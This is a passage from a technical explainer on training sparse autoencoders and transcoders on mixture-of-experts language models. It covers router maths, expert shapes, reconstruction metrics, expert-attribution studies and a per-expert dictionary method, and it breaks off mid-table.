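# Training sparse autoencoders and transcoders on very large mixture-of-experts language models

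## Mixture-of-experts layers and sparse dictionaries

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token. Interpretability research tries to work out what those vectors represent. The individual numbers, or neurons, are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks, called sparse autoencoders and transcoders, on a finished model. These networks rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Researchers hope that a person can say what each direction represents.

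Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders mostly on dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Most large models with public weights are now mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which have many small networks, called experts, in each layer and run only a few of them on each token. This lets a model's size grow much faster than the computation it uses per token. Researchers training a dictionary on an MoE model have to decide where in the layer to attach it and how to handle the experts that did not run.

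### One token through the layer

A layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network works on each token by itself. Each part adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have written. An MoE layer swaps the single feed-forward network for $N$ smaller ones, the experts, and a router that chooses among them. For a token that enters with the vector $x$, the layer's output is

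$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x) \;+\; \sum_{j} E^{\mathrm{shared}}_j(x)$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of $k$ routed experts that the router picks for this token, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is its router weight. The second sum covers shared experts, which run on every token; many models have none. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual router as a single linear map that gives every expert a score and picks the $k$ experts with the highest scores.

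An expert is an ordinary feed-forward network. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the common form as $W_{\text{down}}(W_{\text{up}}x \odot \mathrm{Act}(W_{\text{gate}}x))$. The matrices $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ each map the input $x$ to a vector with one entry per hidden neuron. The network applies the activation function $\mathrm{Act}$ to the second vector and multiplies the two entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the product back to the model's width. The number of hidden neurons is the expert width.

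A toy model has vectors with two entries, four routed experts, $k = 2$ and one shared expert. For a token with $x = (1, 2)$, the router's scores are 2.1, 1.0, −0.5 and −1.0, so only routed experts 1 and 2 run. A softmax over their scores gives router weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If expert 1 outputs $(4, 0)$ and expert 2 outputs $(0, 4)$, their weighted sum is $(3, 1)$. The shared expert adds $(0, 2)$, which makes $y = (3, 3)$, and the residual stream moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(4, 5)$.

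Mixtral 8x7B (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*) uses this softmax over the chosen experts' scores. OLMoE (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*) instead applies the softmax to all the experts' scores before dropping the unchosen experts, so the weights in the toy case are 0.69 and 0.23, which don't add up to one. DeepSeek-V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024) passes each score through a sigmoid, then divides by the total over the chosen experts, which gives 0.55 and 0.45. It also adds a small bias to each expert's score to balance the load across experts, but the bias affects only which experts are chosen, not their router weights.

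The router weight multiplies each expert's output. In the toy case, expert 1 outputs $(4, 0)$ but only $(3, 0)$ reaches the stream, and on another token the same output could arrive at half that strength. Anyone recording activations therefore has to choose whether to record an expert's output before or after weighting.

### The shapes of real models

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | MoE layers | Routed experts per layer | Experts per token | Shared experts | Model width | Expert width |
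|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 13B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4,096 | 14,336 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9B | 1.3B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 3.3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 2,048 | about 768 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 58 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 7,168 | 2,048 |

The rows for Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 come from their developers' reports. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the parameter and expert counts are those that Yoon and colleagues list, and the model width is from the Qwen team's own *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Its expert width follows from arithmetic. Each expert has three matrices of size model width times expert width, so the parameters that a token leaves untouched number

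$$\text{MoE layers} \times (N - k) \times 3 \times \text{model width} \times \text{expert width}$$

For DeepSeek-V3, this formula gives about 634 billion, which matches the difference between its 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Solving the same formula for expert width, using Qwen's difference of 27.2 billion, gives about 768. The routed experts hold roughly 97% of DeepSeek-V3's parameters.

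Newer models continue this trend. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.0 trillion parameters according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). A later revision of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists its successor, K2.5, at the same size, with 32 billion parameters active. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and uses 16 of 896 experts per token according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). If tokens were spread evenly across experts, each expert would receive a quarter of all tokens in Mixtral, about 3% in DeepSeek-V3, and under 2% in Kimi K3.

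The evidence that experts specialise by subject is mixed. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral's routers spread arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers over the experts in nearly the same proportions, but repeatedly sent the tokens for indentation in code to the same experts. Muennighoff and colleagues report specialisation by domain and vocabulary in OLMoE, whose experts are smaller and more numerous than Mixtral's. Some evidence also suggests that experts overlap in what they do. On correct solutions to hard maths problems, Yoon and colleagues replaced the eight experts chosen in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with other sets of eight from the 32 highest-scoring. On 79% of tokens, the replacements still gave the actual next token an average probability above 90%. However, the 47 earlier layers were unchanged and may already have determined the prediction on these easy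 tokens.

### The dictionary

Let $a$ be any vector that the model computes for a token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes $a$ in, squeezes it through a long list of latents of which only a few may be active, and tries to give $a$ back. The TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained at OpenAI, is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

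with the loss $\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2$. Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it responds, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The TopK function keeps the $K$ largest responses and sets the rest to zero. This $K$ counts latents and has nothing to do with the router's $k$. Older SAEs instead used a ReLU, which zeroes negative responses, and added a penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ on the total activity. The penalty pulls all activations towards zero, including the ones that ought to be large, and the researcher has to tune $\lambda$ to reach the desired sparsity. With TopK one simply sets it.

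A transcoder has almost the same parts and a different target. It reads the input $x$ of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and train it on $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where MLP is the original layer. So an SAE on a layer's output describes what the layer wrote, whereas a transcoder also offers an account of which directions in the input led to it. The practical gain is in tracing circuits. The direct contribution of a latent in one layer to a latent in a later layer is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector, and that dot product is the same for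 every input. With SAEs on either side of a layer there is no such fixed number, since the original neurons in between respond differently to each input. The price in interpretability seems to be small. In a blind comparison of 50 random latents from each, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's interpretable. All their models were dense, however, and the largest had 1.4 billion parameters.

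An SAE with $b = 0$, $K = 1$ and two latents along the axes, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, can reconstruct only one entry of the toy layer's output $y = (3, 3)$, so it loses half of the vector's squared length. A third latent with the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ for both encoder and decoder has an activation of 4.2, compared with 3 for each of the other two, so the SAE selects it and reconstructs $(2.52, 3.36)$. This reduces the squared error to 0.36 out of 18, or 2%. A transcoder could produce the same reconstruction from the layer's input $x = (1, 2)$. A latent with encoder vector $(0.2, 2)$ and the same decoder direction would also have an activation of 4.2.

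This is why a dictionary has more latents than the activation has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, but a language model seems to represent far more concepts than that and to use only a few of them on any given token, which suits a long list of overlapping directions. In the toy example, allowing $K = 2$ would have let the two axes reconstruct the vector exactly, but they would have explained nothing because the result would just restate the original vector. *Qwen-Scope* supplies dictionaries for every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 16 and 64 times as many latents as the model's width of 2,048. The Qwen team used only the factor of 16 for its dense models and added the wider dictionaries for its MoE models to capture finer detail.

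How many latents a very large model needs is less clear. In a series of models with the GPT-4 architecture, Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed $K$, larger models required larger dictionaries to reach the same error. But they ranked the models by training compute, which in an MoE scales with active rather than total parameters. Their result therefore does not settle whether a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, needs a dictionary sized for its total or its active parameter count.

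### Measuring a dictionary

The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), over many tokens $t$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert a_t - \hat a_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert a_t - \bar a \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation. Explained variance is one minus this. A dictionary that always returned the average would have an FVU of 1, and a perfect one an FVU of 0; if the average in the toy case is zero, the three-latent dictionary has an FVU of 0.02 on that token. Gao and colleagues report the same quantity as normalised mean squared error. For a transcoder, the layer's true output takes the place of $a_t$ and the prediction that of $\hat a_t$.

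A dictionary with a low FVU may still miss the part of the vector that the model relies on. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real vector and measure how much worse it predicts text. How good the result looks depends heavily on the scale. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, which Muennighoff and colleagues describe as reportedly an MoE. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. On the older scale, where 0% means replacing the vector with zeros and 100% means no damage, the same SAE scores 98.2%. The compute comparison seems much more informative, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

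Dead latents are latents that have stopped activating, usually defined as no activation in 10 million tokens. They take up memory and computation but contribute nothing. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's latents died. An earlier SAE by Templeton and colleagues had 34 million latents, of which 12 million were alive. Initializing each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector works well against this, as does adding a second loss term that trains the dead latents to model the error left by the live ones. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead.

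### Where to read activations in an MoE layer

A dense feed-forward layer has an input, one row of hidden neurons and an output. An MoE layer offers more places to attach a dictionary:

- The residual stream, before or after the layer adds its output. In the toy example these vectors are $(1, 2)$ and $(4, 5)$. They carry what every earlier layer wrote as well.
- The layer input, which the router and all the experts receive. The toy treats it as identical to the residual stream, but most models first rescale the stream to a standard size.
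- Each expert's hidden neurons. In DeepSeek-V3 that means 2,048 numbers for each of the eight chosen experts and for the shared one.
- Each expert's output, either before the router weight, $(4, 0)$, or after it, $(3, 0)$.
- The summed output $y = (3, 3)$, after the layer has combined all its experts.

An SAE can be trained on any of these activations. A transcoder needs both an input and a target to predict. The input is normally the layer input, and the target is either one expert's output or the summed output.

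The residual stream, the layer input and the summed output have a fixed length and exist for every token, as in a dense model. An expert's hidden activations and separate output exist only for the tokens routed to it. One DeepSeek-V3 mixture-of-experts layer has 526,336 hidden neurons across all its experts, and the model computes values for only 3.5% of them on any given token. The other values are missing rather than zero, because the model never computed them. Developers usually place different experts on different GPUs (expert parallelism), so even the computed values are on separate machines.

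## One dictionary for the whole layer

Researchers usually train an SAE on an MoE model as if the model were dense. They pick a vector that exists for every token, either the residual stream or the summed output of the experts, and train one dictionary on it. Code written for dense models works unchanged, every token supplies a training example, and researchers don't have to record which experts ran.

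The drawback is that the dictionary receives only the sum of the experts' outputs. If one expert adds $(2, 0)$ and another adds $(-2, 0)$, the two cancel, and no dictionary trained on the sum can recover either contribution. Complete cancellation is probably rare, but even without it, a latent that responds to Java import statements doesn't show whether one expert or all eight produced the signal. Methods such as NR-SAE avoid this problem by giving each expert its own dictionary, which means training many more dictionaries.

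The older contents of the residual stream also make the dictionary's error figures hard to interpret. Suppose a layer's own output accounts for 10% of the variance of the stream that leaves it. A dictionary with an FVU of 5% could reproduce everything older perfectly and still miss half of what the layer added.

### Dictionaries on the residual stream

*Qwen-Scope* covers two MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with dictionaries trained on the residual stream. Each layer of both models has one dictionary of 32K latents with 50 active per token, and another of 128K latents with 100 active. According to Alibaba Cloud's announcement, the Qwen team trained the SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens from the models' pretraining data. The team discarded activations with extreme norms and added a loss term to reduce dead latents, and it reports that almost all the dictionaries have a negligible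 number of them.

Only the MoE models have 128K dictionaries, but the report doesn't show that they need them. The Qwen team gives no reconstruction error for any dictionary, so we can't tell how much the extra latents help. Even with error figures, we couldn't isolate the effect of dictionary size, because the larger dictionary also has twice as many active latents. The dense Qwen3-1.7B would have been a good control, since it has the same width as Qwen3-30B-A3B and its 32K dictionary with 50 active latents matches the MoE model's smaller one. Comparing the errors of those two dictionaries would indicate whether the MoE's stream is harder to reconstruct. Training a 128K dictionary on each model would then show whether the MoE gains more from the larger size.

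The release provides some evidence that a residual-stream dictionary that ignores experts is useful on an MoE model. Language models occasionally repeat the same text endlessly. The Qwen team looked for latents behind this by taking a repeated token and comparing each latent's activation at the token's first and last occurrence. During reinforcement learning, the team then generated one answer in each group with those latents' directions added to the stream. That answer usually degenerated into repetition, and training taught the model to avoid repeating itself. Qwen3-30B-A3B then repeated itself much less than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its score on MGSM, a multilingual maths test, rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary training. Its score on the commonsense test HellaSwag fell by about one point. The team did not try producing the repetitive answers in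 a simpler way, so the experiment shows that the latents can trigger repetition, but not whether an SAE is needed to do so.

*gpt-oss BatchTopK SAEs* (Arditi, 2025) released residual-stream dictionaries for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose router picks 4 of 32 experts. Each dictionary has 131,072 latents, about 45 times the model's width. The dictionaries use BatchTopK, a variant introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens at once, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one while the average stays fixed.

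In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) measured how well these dictionaries reconstruct the stream at five of the model's 24 layers. With an average of 64 active latents, the FVU was 5.0% at layer 4, rose to 23.2% at layer 16 and fell to 14.6% at layer 20. Allowing 128 active latents reduced the FVU at the worst layer to 19.1%. They used Arditi's dictionaries unchanged but trained their own for OLMoE-1B-7B, which suggests that nobody had published a suitable set for that model. Each has 32,768 latents, with 32 active. Training all four (at layers 3, 7, 11 and 15) on 100 million tokens took about two hours on a single A100 GPU. The FVU was 0.7% at layer 3 and 21.8% at layer 15.

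The 0.7% error probably makes the dictionary look better than it is. If a few tokens have enormous vectors, they make up most of the variance, so a dictionary that reconstructs them accurately will score well even if it reconstructs the other tokens poorly. Still, two hours on one GPU is very little compute, and at this scale an MoE model seems to pose no special obstacle to a residual-stream SAE. Researchers have also trained SAEs on the far larger DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, where collecting the activations is itself a large task.

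### Splitting a latent among the experts

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly at ByteDance, recovered part of the information that a whole-layer dictionary loses. They trained SAEs on the summed output of the experts, which excludes what was already in the residual stream, and then calculated how much each expert contributed to each latent.

The calculation needs only the encoder. Take a latent with encoder vector $w$ and encoder bias $\beta$. Its pre-activation, meaning its response before TopK decides which latents to keep, is

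$$p = w\cdot y + \beta = w\cdot\!\!\sum_{i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x) + \beta = \sum_{i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,\big(w\cdot E_i(x)\big) + \beta$$

The last step holds because the dot product of $w$ with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Each chosen expert therefore has its own term, and these terms plus the bias equal the pre-activation exactly. This is true even though each expert is a nonlinear network, because the formula starts from the expert's output. If TopK keeps the latent, its activation is $p$. In a model with a shared expert, that expert would add another term with a weight of 1.

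Suppose three experts have router weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the latent has $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\beta = -0.3$.

| Expert | Router weight | Output | $w\cdot$ output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $(2, -1)$ | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | $(2, 6)$ | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | $(-3, 1)$ | −1.0 | −0.2 |

The contributions sum to 1.8, and adding the bias of $-0.3$ gives a pre-activation of 1.5. As a check, the layer's summed output is $0.5(2,-1) + 0.3(2,6) + 0.2(-3,1) = (1, 1.5)$, and $w\cdot(1, 1.5) - 0.3$ is also 1.5. Expert 1 has the largest router weight, but nearly all of the latent's activation comes from expert 2. Counting how often the router picks an expert, as most earlier studies of specialisation did, would not show this.

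The same algebra would work for a dictionary on the residual stream, because the stream is also a sum. There would be one term per expert, plus a possibly very large term for everything already in the stream before the layer.

To turn contributions into shares, Zhuo and colleagues set the negative ones to zero and divide each positive one by the sum of the positive ones. In the example, this gives expert 1 a share of 10%, expert 2 a share of 90% and expert 3 nothing. They drop negative contributions because a strong one would switch the latent off, and since they only examine active latents, they would see the weak cases and miss the strong ones. As a result, the shares no longer account exactly for the activation. In the example, the positive contributions total 2.0, while the pre-activation is 1.5. In the layers they studied, between one and two of the eight chosen experts typically made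 a negative contribution to an active latent, but they don't report how large those contributions were.

An expert's overall share of a latent is its average share over the tokens on which the latent is active, so a faint activation counts as much as a strong one. An expert "dominates" a latent if its overall share is at least 20%. The term is loose, since up to five experts could dominate the same latent.

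### How few experts drive a latent

Zhuo and colleagues trained one SAE for each of layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each SAE has $2^{20}$ latents (just over a million), which is 512 times the model's width and eight times as many as the wider *Qwen-Scope* dictionary has, although the two dictionaries take different vectors as input. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 2,048 entries each, so one SAE has about 4.3 billion parameters, more than the 3.3 billion that the whole language model uses on a token.

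The researchers trained each SAE on about 3.2 billion tokens from the corpus used to train Olmo 3, an open language model. Five eighths of the data were pretraining text, a quarter were written-out reasoning and the rest were instruction-following examples. The researchers kept only 512 activations from each document so that each training batch would mix many sources. They started with 1,000 active latents per token and reduced the number to 100 over the first 10,000 steps. They calculated the shares on a separate set of 1.5 billion tokens, on which every latent was active at least once.

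| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | 12.6% | 25.1% | 7.6% |
| Latents that no expert dominates | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Latents with one dominant expert | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Latents with two | 32.5% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| Pairs of experts that dominate no latent in common | 37.8% | 40.5% | 37.5% |

Even with a million latents, the SAE at layer 30 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues also found middle layers harder to reconstruct than early or late ones.

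The experts' shares of a latent's activation are more uneven than the router's weights. At layer 30, Zhuo and colleagues sorted the eight router weights on each token from largest to smallest and averaged them by rank. The top three averages were 0.231, 0.169 and 0.137, and the last was 0.074. They did the same for the eight experts' shares of each active latent and got 0.512, 0.185 and 0.115, with 0.005 in last place. So the largest contributor supplies about half of a latent's activation on average, while the largest router weight is less than a quarter of the total. The other two layers have the same pattern.

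This comparison is weaker evidence of specialisation than it appears, because sorting exaggerates differences. If eight experts had equal router weights and their contributions were independent random draws from an exponential distribution, the largest of the eight shares would average 34%, even though no expert specialised in any latent. Unequal router weights would raise this figure. Some of the gap between 0.231 and 0.512 would therefore exist even if chance alone determined which expert ranked first.

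The counts of dominant experts are better evidence, because they follow the same expert across many tokens and chance differences average out. In all three layers, more than half of the latents have exactly one dominant expert, and at least 85% have one or two. Zhuo and colleagues point out that 20% is far above the 0.8% that each of the 128 experts would have if they all contributed evenly. A fairer baseline is an expert that the router picks every time the latent is active. Such an expert would reach 12.5% if the eight chosen experts had equal shares, and its router weight alone could raise it above 20% if it were consistently the router's first choice. Repeating the count with router weights in place of contributions would show how much of the dominance comes from what the experts compute, but the study doesn't do this.

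Dictionary width could matter as well. SAEs with more latents tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones, and a narrow latent that activates on one kind of token in one kind of text is more likely to depend on a single expert. Zhuo and colleagues trained dictionaries of only one width, so it is unclear whether most latents in a 32K dictionary would also have one or two dominant experts.

### Naming the experts

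If an expert dominates a set of latents, describing those latents also describes the expert. In every layer, each of the 128 experts dominates at least 83 latents, and the average is roughly 10,000. Between 46% and 59% of a typical expert's set belongs to it alone, and most of the overlap is between a small number of pairs of experts.

At layer 30, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 latents from each expert's set and had GPT-5.5 describe each one. For each latent, they gave GPT-5.5 the five passages where it was most active, five random passages where it was active, and the output tokens that its decoder vector makes more or less likely. Some experts had a clear subject. For expert 50, 86.7% of the descriptions concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of descriptions sampled from the other experts. Expert 57 covers front-end web code (78.6% against 3.5%) and expert 1 covers geometry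 (78.1% against 2.0%). These subjects are much narrower than the "code" or "mathematics" labels that earlier work looked for, which may be one reason Jiang and colleagues found so little specialisation by subject in Mixtral.

The descriptions can also reveal what a list of an expert's tokens would miss. The router sends expert 72 mostly words like "the" and "of", but the expert's latents concern either algorithms or exercise and health. One latent is active only on the "less than or equal to" sign in the loop of a binary search.

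Expert 72 also shows that some experts are less clear-cut than the clean examples. When GPT-5.5 condensed each expert's descriptions into a short label, it labelled expert 3 with Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics, and expert 111 with competitive programming in Python and Star Wars. It then sorted the 128 labels into eleven groups. The largest is computing, with 28 experts, followed by text form (punctuation, formatting, encoding errors) with 21 and mathematics and reasoning with 20. In 19 of the 20 pairs of experts whose sets overlap most, both experts are in the same group, compared with 12.8% of all pairs, so the groups partly reflect which latents the experts share. But GPT-5.5 also wrote the descriptions and judged whether they fitted a theme, so its errors could carry through every stage.

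Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis inherits the SAE's faults, since its reconstruction is imperfect and a latent may represent only a fragment of a feature or absorb part of another. These faults matter most for the labels, which come only from layer 30, where the error is largest. The study also covers a single model, on a corpus that may differ from its undisclosed training data. The suggestion that computing has so many experts because the training data contained so much code is therefore, in their word, a conjecture. They propose testing the whole approach directly by removing an expert and checking whether the latents it dominates degrade most. Until someone runs that test, the shares describe where an activation came from on the tokens examined, which is not quite the same as what the model would lose without the expert.

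### Why the router picks an expert

Whole-layer dictionaries can also describe the layer's input. RouterInterp, the method of Lasy and colleagues, uses a dictionary on the residual stream just before the layer to find which latents lead the router to choose a given expert. SAEs suit this task because a router is normally a linear map, so it can only use information that lies along directions in its input.

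Whether an expert runs depends on its competitors' scores as well as its own. Lasy and colleagues therefore define a routing margin for expert $i$,

$$m_i = h_i - \tau_i$$

where $h_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among all the other experts. A positive margin means that the expert runs. In the toy layer of the first section, with scores of 2.1, 1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 and two places to fill, expert 2 has to beat −0.5 and has a margin of 1.5. Expert 3 has to beat 1.0 and has a margin of −1.5.

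The effect of a latent $f$ on this margin is approximately

$$c_{if} = z_f\; d_f\cdot\nabla m_i$$

Here $z_f$ is the latent's activation, $d_f$ is its decoder vector and $\nabla m_i$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the residual stream. The product estimates how much removing the latent would lower the margin. To find latents specific to an expert, Lasy and colleagues average the positive effects over tokens that went to the expert and subtract the average over tokens that didn't. They assign each latent to at most one expert and keep the best 45 for each expert.

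For each of those latents, they then collect passages where the latent is active and the router picks the expert, and passages where the latent is active but the router picks others. Claude Sonnet 5 reads the passages, grouped by latent, and writes a description of when the expert runs. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, tests the description by using it to predict which new passages the expert processed. The expert processed 15 out of every 100 of these passages. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted passages that the expert did process) with recall (the share of passages processed by the expert that the model finds).

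| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Herbst, Wermter and Lee's method | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

Herbst, Wermter and Lee also have a language model describe the expert, but without an SAE. They show it the passages on which the expert's output is largest. They reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but they tested on equal numbers of positive and negative passages, where always predicting yes scores 0.67. Lasy and colleagues also tried showing the language model ordinary passages that the router had sent to the expert, and reached 0.417 on gpt-oss-20b. So the SAE does seem to add something beyond a capable language model reading examples. The SAE-based descriptions are still far from reliable, because their precision on gpt-oss-20b is 0.47,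 which means more than half of the passages they pick out are wrong.

The latents predict routing much better than their descriptions do. Lasy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each expert on the SAE's latent activations. At layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, this approach reached an F1 of 0.73, against 0.30 for token frequencies and 0.59 for a classifier that used the same number of the stream's largest raw entries. The descriptions therefore leave out much of the information in the latents that predicts routing. The latents' advantage also depends on the quality of the SAE. At layer 16, where the FVU is highest, they reached only 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the raw entries.

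Lasy and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, which they call the superposed specialisation hypothesis. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many. They argue that the ones an expert handles are mostly unrelated, rather than closely linked like anatomy, diseases and surgery. For example, expert 2 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b is active on words for bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and the names of electronic components.

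They offer two reasons for this. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference, which is also the standard explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated things. Second, training pushes the router to spread each batch of tokens evenly over the experts, so if a batch holds only a few documents, the router has to divide tokens on the same subject among many experts. The second reason seems weak for OLMoE, whose batches contained about four million tokens and presumably covered many subjects.

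For evidence, they took the 20 most predictive latents of each expert and grouped all the latents' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 in one cluster. On average they fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, at the deepest layer tested in each. Random assignment would give 16.6. This rules out one subject per expert at this level of detail, but the test is very strict, because with 50 clusters even a pure Java expert might have its latents on imports, databases and phone apps in different ones. Both averages are also clearly below 16.6, so each expert's latents tend to be more closely related than chance would make them. A mixture of a few loosely related themes and some strays would fit the numbers about as well as a set of wholly unrelated topics.

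That reading also makes the result easier to reconcile with the Java and geometry experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both studies find that experts specialize much more finely than "code" or "medicine", and both find experts with odd combinations of themes. They differ on how common coherent experts are. This may be because Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each can be narrower. The difference could also come from the methods. Zhuo and colleagues measure what an expert contributes to the layer's output, while Lasy and colleagues measure what in the input leads the router to choose it. An expert could run on many kinds of tokens but make a large, distinctive contribution on only a few of them. Applying both methods to the same layer of one model would separate these explanations.

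## A separate dictionary for each expert

A whole-layer dictionary learns its latents without information about the experts, and researchers work out afterwards which experts each latent depends on. They could instead train a small dictionary for each expert and use it only on the tokens routed to that expert. There is some reason to expect this to work, because Zhuo and colleagues found that over half the latents in their whole-layer dictionaries have exactly one dominant expert. Dividing a dictionary by expert might therefore split up relatively few latents.

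Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, tested the idea with a method they call NR-SAE. They asked whether information about which experts the model selected helps a dictionary reconstruct those experts' output. The model selects experts whenever it runs, so getting this information takes no extra computation.

### How NR-SAE works

Bistras and Johnson used Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives its shape: 30 layers, each with 128 routed experts of which 8 run on any token, a model width of 2,816 and an expert width of 704. They worked on layer 15 only. Each routed expert there gets its own dictionary of 512 latents, which they call a bank, so the layer has 65,536 latents in total. For each token:

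1. The model's router, which stays frozen, picks eight experts as usual, and the experts compute their outputs.
2. The eight matching banks open, which makes 4,096 latents available. The other 120 banks do nothing.
3. Each open bank takes in its expert's output, before the router weight, and keeps its four most active latents.
4. The bank reconstructs that one expert's output from those four latents. Over all eight banks, the token uses at most 32.

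Leaving out an average vector that all the banks share, the reconstruction for expert $i$ is

$$\hat E_i = W^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}_4\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}\,u + b^{(i)})\big)$$

For the SAE, $u$ is the expert's own output $E_i(x)$. Bistras and Johnson also trained a transcoder version, where $u$ is the layer input $x$. All eight open banks then receive the same vector, and each predicts its own expert's output from it.

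The loss brings in the router weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum \lVert g_i(x)\,(E_i(x) - \hat E_i)\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g_i(x)\,(E_i(x) - \bar E)\rVert^2}$$

Both sums run over the tokens in a batch and the eight experts chosen for each, and $\bar E$ is the average expert output. This is the FVU from the first section, applied to one weighted expert output at a time. In the toy layer, experts 1 and 2 had router weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so an error in expert 1's output would add nine times as much to the FVU as an error of the same size in expert 2's.

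However, each active expert gets four latents regardless of its router weight, so one that barely affects the layer's output gets as many as the one with the largest weight. Choosing the best 32 latents across all the open banks would probably give a better reconstruction with the same total.

The banks are also small. Dictionaries normally have more latents than the activation has dimensions, but here each expert has 704 hidden neurons and only 512 latents. If each neuron responds to several unrelated things, 512 latents are too few to represent each of those things separately. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in experts respond to unrelated things less than neurons in dense models do, so keeping an expert's four largest neuron activations might be a strong baseline. Bistras and Johnson suggest comparing their dictionaries with this baseline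 but haven't done so.

### What the three controls isolate

NR-SAE could do well for reasons unrelated to the experts' identities. It stores many latents, selects from a short list of them on each token, and divides the data among many small banks. Bistras and Johnson therefore trained three other layouts with the same loss and the same limit of 32 latents per token.

| Layout | What determines the bank | Banks × latents | Latents stored | Latents available per token |
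|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | Which expert ran | 128 × 512 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Wide rank banks | The expert's rank on this token | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Narrow rank banks | The expert's rank on this token | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
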